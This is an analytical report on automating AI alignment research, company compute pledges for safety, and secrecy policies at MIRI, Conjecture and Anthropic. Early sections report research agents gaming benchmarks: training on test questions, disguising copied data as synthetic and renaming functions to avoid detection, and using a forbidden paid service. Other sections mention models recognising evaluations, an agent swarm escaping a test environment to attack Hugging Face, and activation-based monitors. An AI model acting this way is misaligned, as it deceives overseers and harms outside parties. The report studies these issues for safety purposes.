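Automated checks flagged 23 violations among a group of agents that Rank and colleagues added to their evaluation. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into their training data and passed them off as synthetic, and one of these, running Opus 4.6, renamed functions to make the copies harder to spot. An agent running the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official version of the model it was supposed to train. An agent running one of OpenAI's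 models noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with a paid service, struggled for hours, and then did so anyway. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a later test for cheating by research agents, suggests that several of PostTrainBench's very specific rules were added to stop tricks that had come up in early trials.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, because the best agent, with Opus 4.6, was also flagged for cheating most often, 12 times in 84 runs. Their results don't support this very well, because the second-best agent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags. The experiments do show that agents also cheat outside alignment research. An agent under pressure to raise a number may look for shortcuts whatever the number measures.

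### Whether automation favours capability

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that capability research has many more scores that agents could raise than alignment research does. Tests of code and mathematics give an agent clear feedback, and a model can't fake a correct answer to a hard problem. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model is honest or would accept correction, which is harder to define and measure. They also face conceptual questions that no experiment can settle, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to disagree.

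A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it was aware of being evaluated in 29% of test transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. A new alignment test won't expose such a model if it recognises that test too, whereas in capability testing, a new set of mathematics questions will expose a model that an agent trained on the old ones.

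PostTrainBench partly supports the idea that easy grading speeds up automated research. With Opus 4.6 as the agent, the score for calling software tools, which a program can check exactly, rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. The score for creative writing, which an AI judge grades, rose only from 1.3% to 7.8%, while the official models scored 70.2%. But clear grading doesn't help an agent much if it can't find a method that works. Competition mathematics also has exact answers, yet the agent raised that score only from 1.7% to 5.0%, compared with 29.2% for the official models.

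The August study shows that some alignment work is easy to grade. Its agents made steady progress on ten faults, getting feedback after every half-hour of training. However, Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because tests for them already existed. They warn that more serious faults may appear only when an agent has been working on its own for days, in which case developers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. They don't expect alignment progress to stop, but fear it could become slower than capability progress, where feedback is easier to get.

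The August agents scored about 150 methods per fault in two days or less. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need about three months to score the same number. Long tasks also slow down capability research, but a capability researcher learns something from every run, since the model either finishes the task or doesn't. About 400 runs are enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points. To be 95% confident that a dangerous act happens less than once in a thousand runs, a researcher needs about 3,000 runs without seeing it.

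#### Errors that nobody notices

Automated research could also produce a convincing but wrong case that a system is safe, which is worse than slow progress because it is harder to notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe this risk in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that it could arise even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, because the research includes what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a collection of test results justifies releasing a model is plausibly one of these tasks.

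People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect more trouble from agents. Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for. Agents' solutions may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate. And agents that share weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent researchers.

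The cheating in the April study illustrates part of this. The researchers worked hard to make their tests resistant to tricks but failed to predict the ones the agents used. They caught these tricks because the problem had correct labels to compare with. On a fuzzy task, they would have had only their own judgement of whether the agents' argument was sound.

Chen and colleagues accept this limit and make no claim about hard-to-supervise research. Anthropic likewise says that alignment research often involves fuzzier problems than capability research does, and that its April success doesn't mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much solving the easy problems will help with the hard ones than about the evidence so far.

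#### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who proposed the model of a safety range and a capability frontier, takes these difficulties seriously but still thinks automating alignment research is worth trying. In essays from 2025, he argues that if AI agents greatly speed up capability work, human researchers alone probably can't make alignment keep pace. As a first goal, he proposes agents that do alignment research as well as the best human experts and that people have good reason to trust. These agents wouldn't need to be able to align a vastly superhuman system straight away.

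He separates experiments from conceptual work. Developers can automate alignment experiments first, because people can evaluate them about as well as experiments in other sciences. They can then use what they learn to find better ways to train and check agents for conceptual work, where even experts often disagree about what is good. He recognises that the plan can fail if the agents secretly work against it, or if developers don't give it enough time and resources.

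The August study supports the first step, at least for faults with good tests. The second step is much less certain. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general solution would let people train agents on tasks they can't grade well, but the only trial on a production model so far has shown no clear gain. Bowkis and colleagues also see generalisation from easier tasks as one of the two leading candidates for training agents on fuzzy tasks, along with better oversight methods, and they expect new difficulties with both. A developer that waits for the second step to succeed can follow Carlsmith's plan without ending up in the situation Bowkis and colleagues fear, but one that is a few weeks ahead of its rivals may settle for the safety case it already has.

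Carlsmith's argument from time is stronger, because capability researchers already use agents. Suppose agents make capability research four times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast. Alignment research then moves at half the speed of capability research if alignment researchers use agents, and at a quarter if they refuse. Companies could raise that ratio by giving more of the agents' labour to safety, or by letting new models do safety research first, as Anthropic does by exempting it from the 14-day wait before new models may do capability research. Without such measures, alignment falls further behind when both sides use agents than when neither does. The argument justifies using agents for alignment once capability teams have them, but not hurrying to build better ones.

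## Compute, staff and AI labour promised to safety

Even if AI agents become good at alignment research, a company still has to provide chips to run them and people to check their work, which it could instead use to finish its next model sooner. OpenAI made the best-known promise about this choice in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and then run it on a very large scale.

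### The 20% pledge

OpenAI wrote that it would dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to safety work over the next four years. Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

The promise could be read in several ways. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. It could keep the promise by giving the team 2,000 of them for all four years. It could also read the promise as 2,000 chips' worth of computing for one year, spread over four years, which would give the team 500 chips at a time. Or it could provide almost nothing for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by that date, it became a smaller share of the company's compute as OpenAI grew. If OpenAI had 80,000 chips in total, 2,000 would be 2.5% of them.

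ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' policies, notes that OpenAI didn't say how it would measure the compute or how anyone could verify the commitment. The commitment's four years end in July 2027, so on the most generous reading OpenAI still has time to meet it.

According to sources who spoke to Fortune (2024), OpenAI never fulfilled its compute pledge, and its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five people familiar with the team supported his account.

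Competition may be only part of the explanation. The same five people told Fortune that the problems got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, who led the team, sat on the board and had voted for the removal. That would probably have made it harder for the team to get chips even without pressure from rivals.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was folding the team's work into its wider research. That summer it told US senators that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the commitment had always applied to the whole company and not to one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligence, whereas "safety" can also include misuse filters and pre-release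 tests, which OpenAI needed for its products anyway. The later commitment is therefore much easier to keep, although it sounds more generous because it no longer refers only to the compute of 2023.

By the standard for diversion set out at the start, the evidence in the Superalignment case includes a public promise and staff testimony that OpenAI broke it, but no record of where the chips went instead. If OpenAI used all of its compute for other work, rather than the 80% its promise allowed, it had at most 25% more compute for that work. OpenAI has said that its compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that adds 25% in about two and a half months. The loss to alignment was probably larger than the gain to capability, because a small team that gets only a fraction of its budget may have to drop whole projects.

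### OpenAI's safety teams after 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. In February 2026 it dissolved its Mission Alignment team, a small group that explained the company's mission to staff and the public. That closure probably took little away from research. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, safety now reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president. Safety staff who want to delay a model therefore have to persuade the executive in charge of research. The arrangement could also help them if it brings them closer to the people who allocate compute.

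Researchers outside safety were also short of chips. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that, according to people close to the company, executives often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on large language models, or granted too little to validate an idea. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also felt neglected. Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests. In this case, competition clearly led OpenAI to favour its main product over everything else when allocating compute, which can leave alignment research short along with many other kinds of work.

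Chen rejected this account. He told The Irish Times that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment. Both sides could be right, because work on a better language model can count as both foundational research and an improvement to ChatGPT.

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and criticised the company's safety culture, as Zvi reports. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the same time, though the dismissals alone don't show how much work the company devotes to safety. Robinson complained partly about the kind of staff it hires. In three and a half years, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague who had worked on aeroplane safety or on preventing nuclear meltdowns. He also said that alignment is held back because nobody yet knows how to do it, not because it lacks resources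 or effort. If he is right, the full 20% might have produced less progress than the Superalignment team hoped, though a team that doesn't know how to solve a problem may need a lot of experiments to find out.

A safety team's work can continue after the team is closed. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now applies its main alignment techniques, including better reward models and training for honesty, at more stages of reinforcement learning. This may do more for safety than a separate team whose findings nobody uses. But it makes the safety effort harder to measure, because OpenAI could classify work on a better reward model as either alignment or capability.

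### How much of the research AI systems do

By 2026 the companies could assign AI labour as well as staff. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It counts work as led by Claude even when people supervise it. It also used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on how accurately Claude rates its own contribution.

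The figure covers AI research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the work Claude leads is on alignment. If nine-tenths of all the work were on capability and one-tenth on alignment, Claude could reach 26% by leading 29% of the capability work and none of the alignment work, or by leading 18% of the capability work and all of the alignment work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, made a more thorough measurement. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Zvi quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys by team, and spending on AI agents over time, and it interviewed about 15 key employees.

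METR's main calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

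METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, with a warning that the number is uncertain. If that estimate is right, AI help accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, and without it Anthropic would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. Most of the help comes from researchers using Claude as an assistant. METR judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

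The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports both caveats. It also reports that METR's figure exceeds the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, there were three of these models, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

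Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. The review also cited METR's previous research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. Researchers who write code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish, so their research may speed up by much less.

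Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes a line of code is worth as much as before, although agents may write longer code for the same job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

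OpenAI's agents also still depend on people. OpenAI says that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output.

METR's headline result is about capability, and nobody has published a similar index of how much Anthropic's alignment research has sped up. The capability index also doesn't isolate capability work. If Claude helped develop a method that made models follow instructions more faithfully, the models would probably score higher on ordinary tests, and METR's calculation would include the gain.

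### Who gets the AI labour

Several companies plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research once those systems are about as capable as human researchers. One critic doubts that they will, because AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small share of them to alignment. The critic argues that if it made sense to use most human-level AI systems for alignment, it would make sense to use most human researchers for it too. The critic therefore expects companies to divide AI labour as they divide human labour, with nearly all of it going to capability.

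Competition would strengthen the habit. The first company to build such systems will probably have a rival a few months behind, and it can again cite that rival as a reason not to move the systems to alignment work.

A company could argue that today's models aren't dangerous enough to justify shifting resources to safety, but that human-level models will be. A critic could reply that if the company means to put safety first later, it could show this by doing so now. That isn't quite fair to a company that thinks safety work will be more productive with better models. But the company would need to say in advance what would trigger the shift, because otherwise it can always decide that the time hasn't come.

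A different reply accepts the critic's prediction but not the conclusion. If a company consistently gives 5% of its resources to alignment, that 5% will produce far more research as its AI systems improve, so alignment might keep pace with capability. Alignment research could even speed up more than capability research if it needs less compute. For example, if the company had ten times as much research labour but the same number of chips, capability researchers, who need large training runs to test many of their ideas, might work three times as fast. Alignment researchers who mostly need small experiments, or only arguments, might work six times as fast. The rate of alignment progress relative to capability progress would then double, although alignment's share of the labour hadn't changed.

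Some evidence supports the idea that alignment needs less compute. The agents in Anthropic's August study needed about half an hour on one GPU to test each method. But one of Fortune's sources said a shortage of compute held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, and safety tests for rare failures in long tasks can require thousands of runs. Checking the most capable models takes much more compute than conceptual research or small experiments.

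METR's findings weaken the other half of the reply, which depends on capability research running short of compute. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data would significantly hold back capability over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. If METR is right, extra AI labour will speed up capability research a good deal, and a constant 5% for alignment looks less reassuring.

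The person who made this reply also thought that pausing capability work at roughly human-level AI to spend even a few years on safety would improve the situation enormously, but didn't expect this to happen. So the two sides disagree mainly about how bad it would be if companies gave safety only a small share, and much less about whether they will.

### The moves towards safety in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both moved resources to safety. OpenAI acted first, after a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run. In an August interview quoted by Zvi, Altman said the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models. He later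 called the incident the "biggest single redirection" in the company's safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

Monitoring is valuable because it might catch the next escape, but it isn't alignment research. OpenAI describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It estimates that this uses about 20% as much compute as running the models it monitors. The match with the 20% pledged in 2023 is a coincidence. At that rate, a company whose agents use 100 units of compute on capability research needs another 20 to monitor them. If it counts those 20 units as safety spending, that spending will rise whenever it does more capability work, even if it never runs another alignment experiment.

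OpenAI also said that it was moving safety and alignment work first into the more secure environments it now required for Astra, its most capable model at the time. This gave safety work real priority, because other work on the model had to wait, but capability work as a whole may not have slowed much. The Next Web reports that in the week after OpenAI imposed these requirements, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. If Astra-class models had been using about 23% of the chips before, the rise elsewhere would have absorbed all the chips they lost. Some of the other models may have been used for safety research, but the two percentages don't show whether they were.

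Anthropic postponed its next training run. Amodei said the delay let the company move more people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mathur's article on the delay puts the number of staff moved at 100. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

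Anthropic gave up time to do this work, so it is harder to dismiss than a promise. However, much of the work was on security, which also keeps competitors from stealing a valuable model, so Anthropic would have had good commercial reasons to fix many of the 18,000 issues anyway. Its prospectus warns that safety measures could slow the company down. That warning mainly protects Anthropic from lawsuits and isn't evidence that the measures have slowed it much, but it does mean that shareholders can't claim surprise if they do.

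The policy advocate Nathan Calvin doubts Anthropic's commitment to slowing down, partly because of the 26% figure and the company's massive use of internal compute to speed up AI research. According to Zvi's summary of the exchange, Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. That may be so, but a company that automates its research gets faster by default, and moving a hundred people to safety has to be weighed against that.

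Management at both companies moved resources within weeks once it wanted to. At OpenAI, a public pledge had less effect in 2023 and 2024 than a serious incident did in 2026. It will be clearer whether the change lasts when training is back at full speed and a competitor has just released something better.

### How an outsider could check

An imaginary company has 1,000 units of compute and has promised 20% of them to safety. It uses 20 units for alignment experiments, 20 for testing models before release, 60 for post-training that makes its products safer and more useful, and 100 for monitoring its agents. The other 800 go to capability work and serving customers.

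| What the company counts as safety | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Alignment experiments | 2% |
| The above and tests before release | 4% |
| The above and post-training that also improves the product | 10% |
| The above and monitoring | 20% |

The company can truthfully say that it has kept its promise even though, as a critic could point out, it spends only 2% on alignment research. To assess the company's claim, an outsider needs separate figures for each kind of work and a definition of what counts towards the promise, written before the company started counting. The definition also has to specify the total from which the company calculates the percentage, which OpenAI's pledge did only in part.

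The figures should cover the chips that teams used, because executives can withdraw an allocation when a launch is late. A record of refused requests would help show whether a safety team with a low figure was short of chips or didn't need more. For AI labour, the company could report how much it spends on running agents for each kind of research. For staff, it could report how many of the people who moved to safety are still there six months later, and what they did before.

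Monthly figures would be more informative than a yearly total, because a respectable yearly average could hide drops in the share given to alignment. If that share drops each time a rival releases a better model, competition is diverting the resources. With monthly figures, outsiders could also see whether alignment teams lost compute along with the image and video teams during a code red like OpenAI's in December 2025.

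Companies will object that such figures help their competitors. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that withholding these details makes METR's work harder to check.

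That is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding a percentage. Learning that Anthropic gives 6% of its compute to alignment experiments doesn't show a competitor how to train a better model. METR already had access to figures for training compute by domain and spending on agents, and outside evaluators now work inside the company, so someone independent could verify the percentage without publishing the underlying data.

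## Keeping alignment methods unpublished

Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to avoid showing competitors how to go faster. Some alignment researchers have also withheld their own findings because they feared that AI developers would use them for capability work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made this its general policy in 2018, and the start-up Conjecture wrote detailed rules for it in 2022. Anthropic, by contrast, lets anyone download several of its alignment tools.

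### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, long before the large AI companies took an interest in alignment. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (November 2018) that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. AI researchers normally posted their papers freely online, and Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen so far to worries about publishing dangerous work.

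MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train neural networks. It wanted a method that people could understand from the start. Soares couldn't tell whether success would also help capability researchers, and he explained why with two comparisons. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. This keeps errors under control but doesn't make any calculation faster, so MIRI should publish an insight of that kind as widely as possible. Probability theory isn't enough to build a program that recognises a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's insights were more like probability theory, publishing them might do harm, and it could take years to find out which kind they were.

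Soares also had reasons for not publishing that had little to do with competitors. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they held back from ideas they hadn't yet checked for capability implications, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings where everyone knew nothing would get out. Writing for outsiders took time, and Soares thought few of them got much from MIRI's half-finished ideas.

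Soares expected secrecy to make recruitment, fundraising, getting outside feedback and administration substantially harder. He also conceded that the worry about helping capability research matters less if existing methods are already close to human-level AI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence that research. By that argument, the case for keeping such distant theoretical work secret is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2018.

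#### What it was like to work there

MIRI was already secretive before it announced the policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since the answer might reveal that somebody had a secret project. She objected that this rule hid only who had secrets, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build an AI. Soares replied that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he felt she had misconstrued some of their conversations.

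A later team had more trouble getting outside feedback. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes the year that Kwa, who later worked at METR, spent in a group of mostly junior researchers mentored by Soares. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from them because he thought they were close to capability insights. The team shared little with other alignment researchers, fearing that Soares's way of thinking would reach OpenAI through those researchers. Before sharing an idea, they would have had to work out which of Soares's ideas it came from, so they mostly didn't bother. When they finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them sooner.

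A member of the team later estimated, roughly, that there was perhaps a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for capability work. If it was, it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if they talked to many people without publishing. On these guesses, caution reduced the risk from 7.5% to about 2%. That reduction could matter a lot if the harm were large, but the team was stuck and needed the advice.

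Some of the team blamed secrecy, but Jeremy Gillen found the requirements basically reasonable and thought that poor communication with Soares had slowed the project by about half. Soares said that his agreement required the team to defer on confidentiality to one of its own members and that member's judgement, not to him, and that the others may never have learned this. If so, the project was held back partly because people followed a stricter rule than the one they had agreed to.

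#### What became of the research

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main secret project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep focusing on it. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left. Most of MIRI's other research also remained undisclosed by default, although its researchers published several theoretical papers and essays that year.

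Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since ambitious theoretical research often fails in public too, but it made the failure less useful. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that for some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or how it went. A group with a similar idea today might spend two years learning that it doesn't work.

Withholding research affected MIRI's funding less than one might expect. MIRI received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, along with other large gifts, and held no formal fundraiser that winter. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader still objected to donating to an organisation that withheld so much. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI wasn't why MIRI published no full list of its outputs and spending. The employee considered the research push of 2020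 and 2021 the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. By then MIRI had largely moved to policy and public outreach, a change it announced in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*.

### Conjecture's rules on hazardous information

MIRI's announcement explained its reasons at length but gave few procedures. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much more practical. Conjecture experimented on large language models and expected that some of its alignment research would reveal ways to make AI more capable. It used "infohazard" to mean information that brings human-level AI closer.

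Conjecture classed every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while private information could be shared with a group, such as the staff of another alignment organisation. A project was secret by default if it could conceivably lead to capability progress. A coordinator, initially the chief executive, Connor Leahy, knew about all the secret and private projects. Staff could say they were working on something secret but nothing more, which avoids Taylor's objection to MIRI's earlier rule. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job.

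Conjecture's rules made information harder to release than to restrict. A secret project could move to the less restricted "private" level only if all its members and the coordinator agreed. Making it public required the agreement of all members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom Conjecture was still recruiting when it published the rules.

The company used a calculation to explain why it shares secrets with only a few people. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If only five people know, it rises to 77%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it illustrates why a company can't expect to keep secrets that it shares with every employee.

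Conjecture openly acknowledged that secrecy was emotionally hard on its staff, who were mostly young immigrants. They socialised mostly with colleagues, and often talked about work when they did. Conjecture suggested that people shouldn't work only on secret projects, partly because lonely or stressed employees are more likely to leak. One reader thought that consulting outsiders would make decisions take months instead of days, and that a chief executive who was the only person to know every secret would have nobody to discuss strategy with. Another pointed out that the more people knew a secret, the harder it became to release, because each of them had a veto.

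Conjecture planned to review the rules every quarter, but it doesn't seem to have published an account of how they worked in practice. In 2023 it turned to a new research programme, and many of its interpretability researchers left. There is no public evidence that the rules prevented a capability gain, though successful secrecy would leave little evidence.

### Anthropic's open tools

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which automates the search for misbehaviour in AI models. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company that uses it. One AI model then plays the people and software that the tested model deals with, and another scores the conversations for behaviours such as deception and flattery. Anthropic argued that no single organisation could find all the ways models might fail, so other researchers needed good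 tools too.

Anthropic had made a similar argument in May 2025 when it released software for circuit tracing, an interpretability method that maps which features inside a model led to a particular output. It said that understanding of AI lagged far behind AI's capabilities, and that the release would let many more people study models whose weights are public.

Both tools have the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, including for capability work, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. A company could have Petri score how well a model finishes its tasks instead of how often it deceives people, and train on the results. An engineer could use circuit tracing to find out why a model makes arithmetic errors. No one seems to have published a large capability gain from either tool, but a company that achieved one would have little reason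 to disclose it.

Anthropic could have chosen a stricter licence. BigScience, an open research project, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 with a list of forbidden uses. A ban on capability work would be much harder to enforce than a ban on using the model to harass people, because the work would happen inside a company and leave no visible trace in its product. The licence would also have to define capability work, which is often hard to separate from alignment work.

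### How much time secrecy buys

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an alignment method also speeds up capability progress by 5%, and rivals would discover it on their own in four months. If its inventors publish it, rivals move 5% faster from the first day. If they keep it secret, rivals move at their old speed for four months. Writing T for the time until rediscovery and g for the speed-up, secrecy delays the rivals by

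delay = T × g / (1 + g).

With T at 122 days and g at 0.05, that is about six days. Safety researchers outside the organisation go without the method for those four months. If it would have made their work 30% faster, they lose 28 days of progress by the same formula.

| Capability speed-up | Time until rediscovery | Delay for rivals | Safety progress lost outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 6 days | 28 days |
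| 20% | 4 months | 20 days | 28 days |
| 5% | 2 years | 35 days | 5.5 months |
| 20% | 2 years | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 50% | 2 years | 8 months | 5.5 months |

The longer other researchers would take to rediscover a method, the more the decision to publish it matters. The delay isn't by itself a reason for secrecy, because it increases the benefits and harms of secrecy in proportion. The case for secrecy is stronger when the method helps capability work more. A researcher deciding whether to publish therefore mainly needs to know how much the method helps alignment work compared with capability work, as Hobbhahn and Chan recommended for interpretability findings.

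The last two columns aren't directly comparable. A delay in capability gives every safety researcher more time, including those inside the companies, while the loss falls only on outside researchers. If outsiders do a fifth of all safety research, their loss of 28 days equals about six days of the whole field's work, and the first case is roughly a tie. If they do half, publishing is clearly better. The loss may also last longer than the table suggests, because a rival that rediscovers the method after four months may keep it private too, leaving outside safety researchers without it.

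A general policy of secrecy can delay rivals for longer. An organisation that withheld ten such methods, each worth a separate 5%, would delay its rivals by about 47 days if they took four months to rediscover all ten. MIRI's concern about insights comparable to probability theory also covers cases far below the bottom row. But a researcher who can't predict which insights will matter that much has to accept the drawbacks of secrecy for all of them.

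### Secrecy doesn't stop private use

The calculation assumes that the inventors don't use the method for capability work themselves. That was plausible for MIRI, which had no AI product and no plans for one, but it's much less plausible for a company racing other AI developers.

If the company with the best model keeps the method secret and uses it, the frontier advances as fast as it would have after publication, and only the company's rivals slow down. In the first case in the table, the leader gains six days on them, or about 0.2 points on Epoch's index. With a 20% speed-up and two years of secrecy, it gains four months, a longer lead than any model since GPT-4 had held by July 2026. A larger benefit to capability strengthens the case for keeping a method secret, but it also increases what a company would gain by using the method in secret.

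A careful leader could spend those four months on safety, but nothing obliges it to. A company that keeps a method secret and also doesn't use it gives up a commercial advantage, and it would get no credit for its restraint because nobody outside the company knows it has that advantage.

Conjecture's rules restricted what people could disclose. One hazard they listed was letting outsiders know that Conjecture had used a published technique to train networks faster, so the company was prepared to use such techniques quietly. To prevent alignment methods from being diverted to capability work, it would also have needed a rule about how they were used, and someone to check that the rule was followed.

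Frontier developers have also become more secretive for commercial and reputational reasons. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began around 2022 to restrict what their staff could publish, as they commercialised their products. Communications teams worried that publications would help competitors or alarm the public. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of reviewers who mostly commented on how a paper would look, and said that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about the benefits of AI faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

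It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company keeps a method unpublished out of caution or for commercial advantage. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's architecture and training method, citing both competition and safety. Both reasons may have been sincere, but secrecy is weak evidence of concern for safety when a company also has a commercial reason for it.

### Staff who change employer

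Unpublished methods can also spread when researchers change jobs, which AI researchers do often. Anthropic and DeepMind both gained people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, and both companies could benefit from what those people had learned without stolen documents.

Confidentiality agreements work best for code and data, and are much less effective for knowledge of which approaches work and which don't. Kwa's team couldn't reliably separate Soares's ideas from its own while working with him every few weeks, and an employee who has spent years at a company would find it even harder. A researcher at a new job can suggest a promising experiment without revealing anything a court would recognise as a secret.

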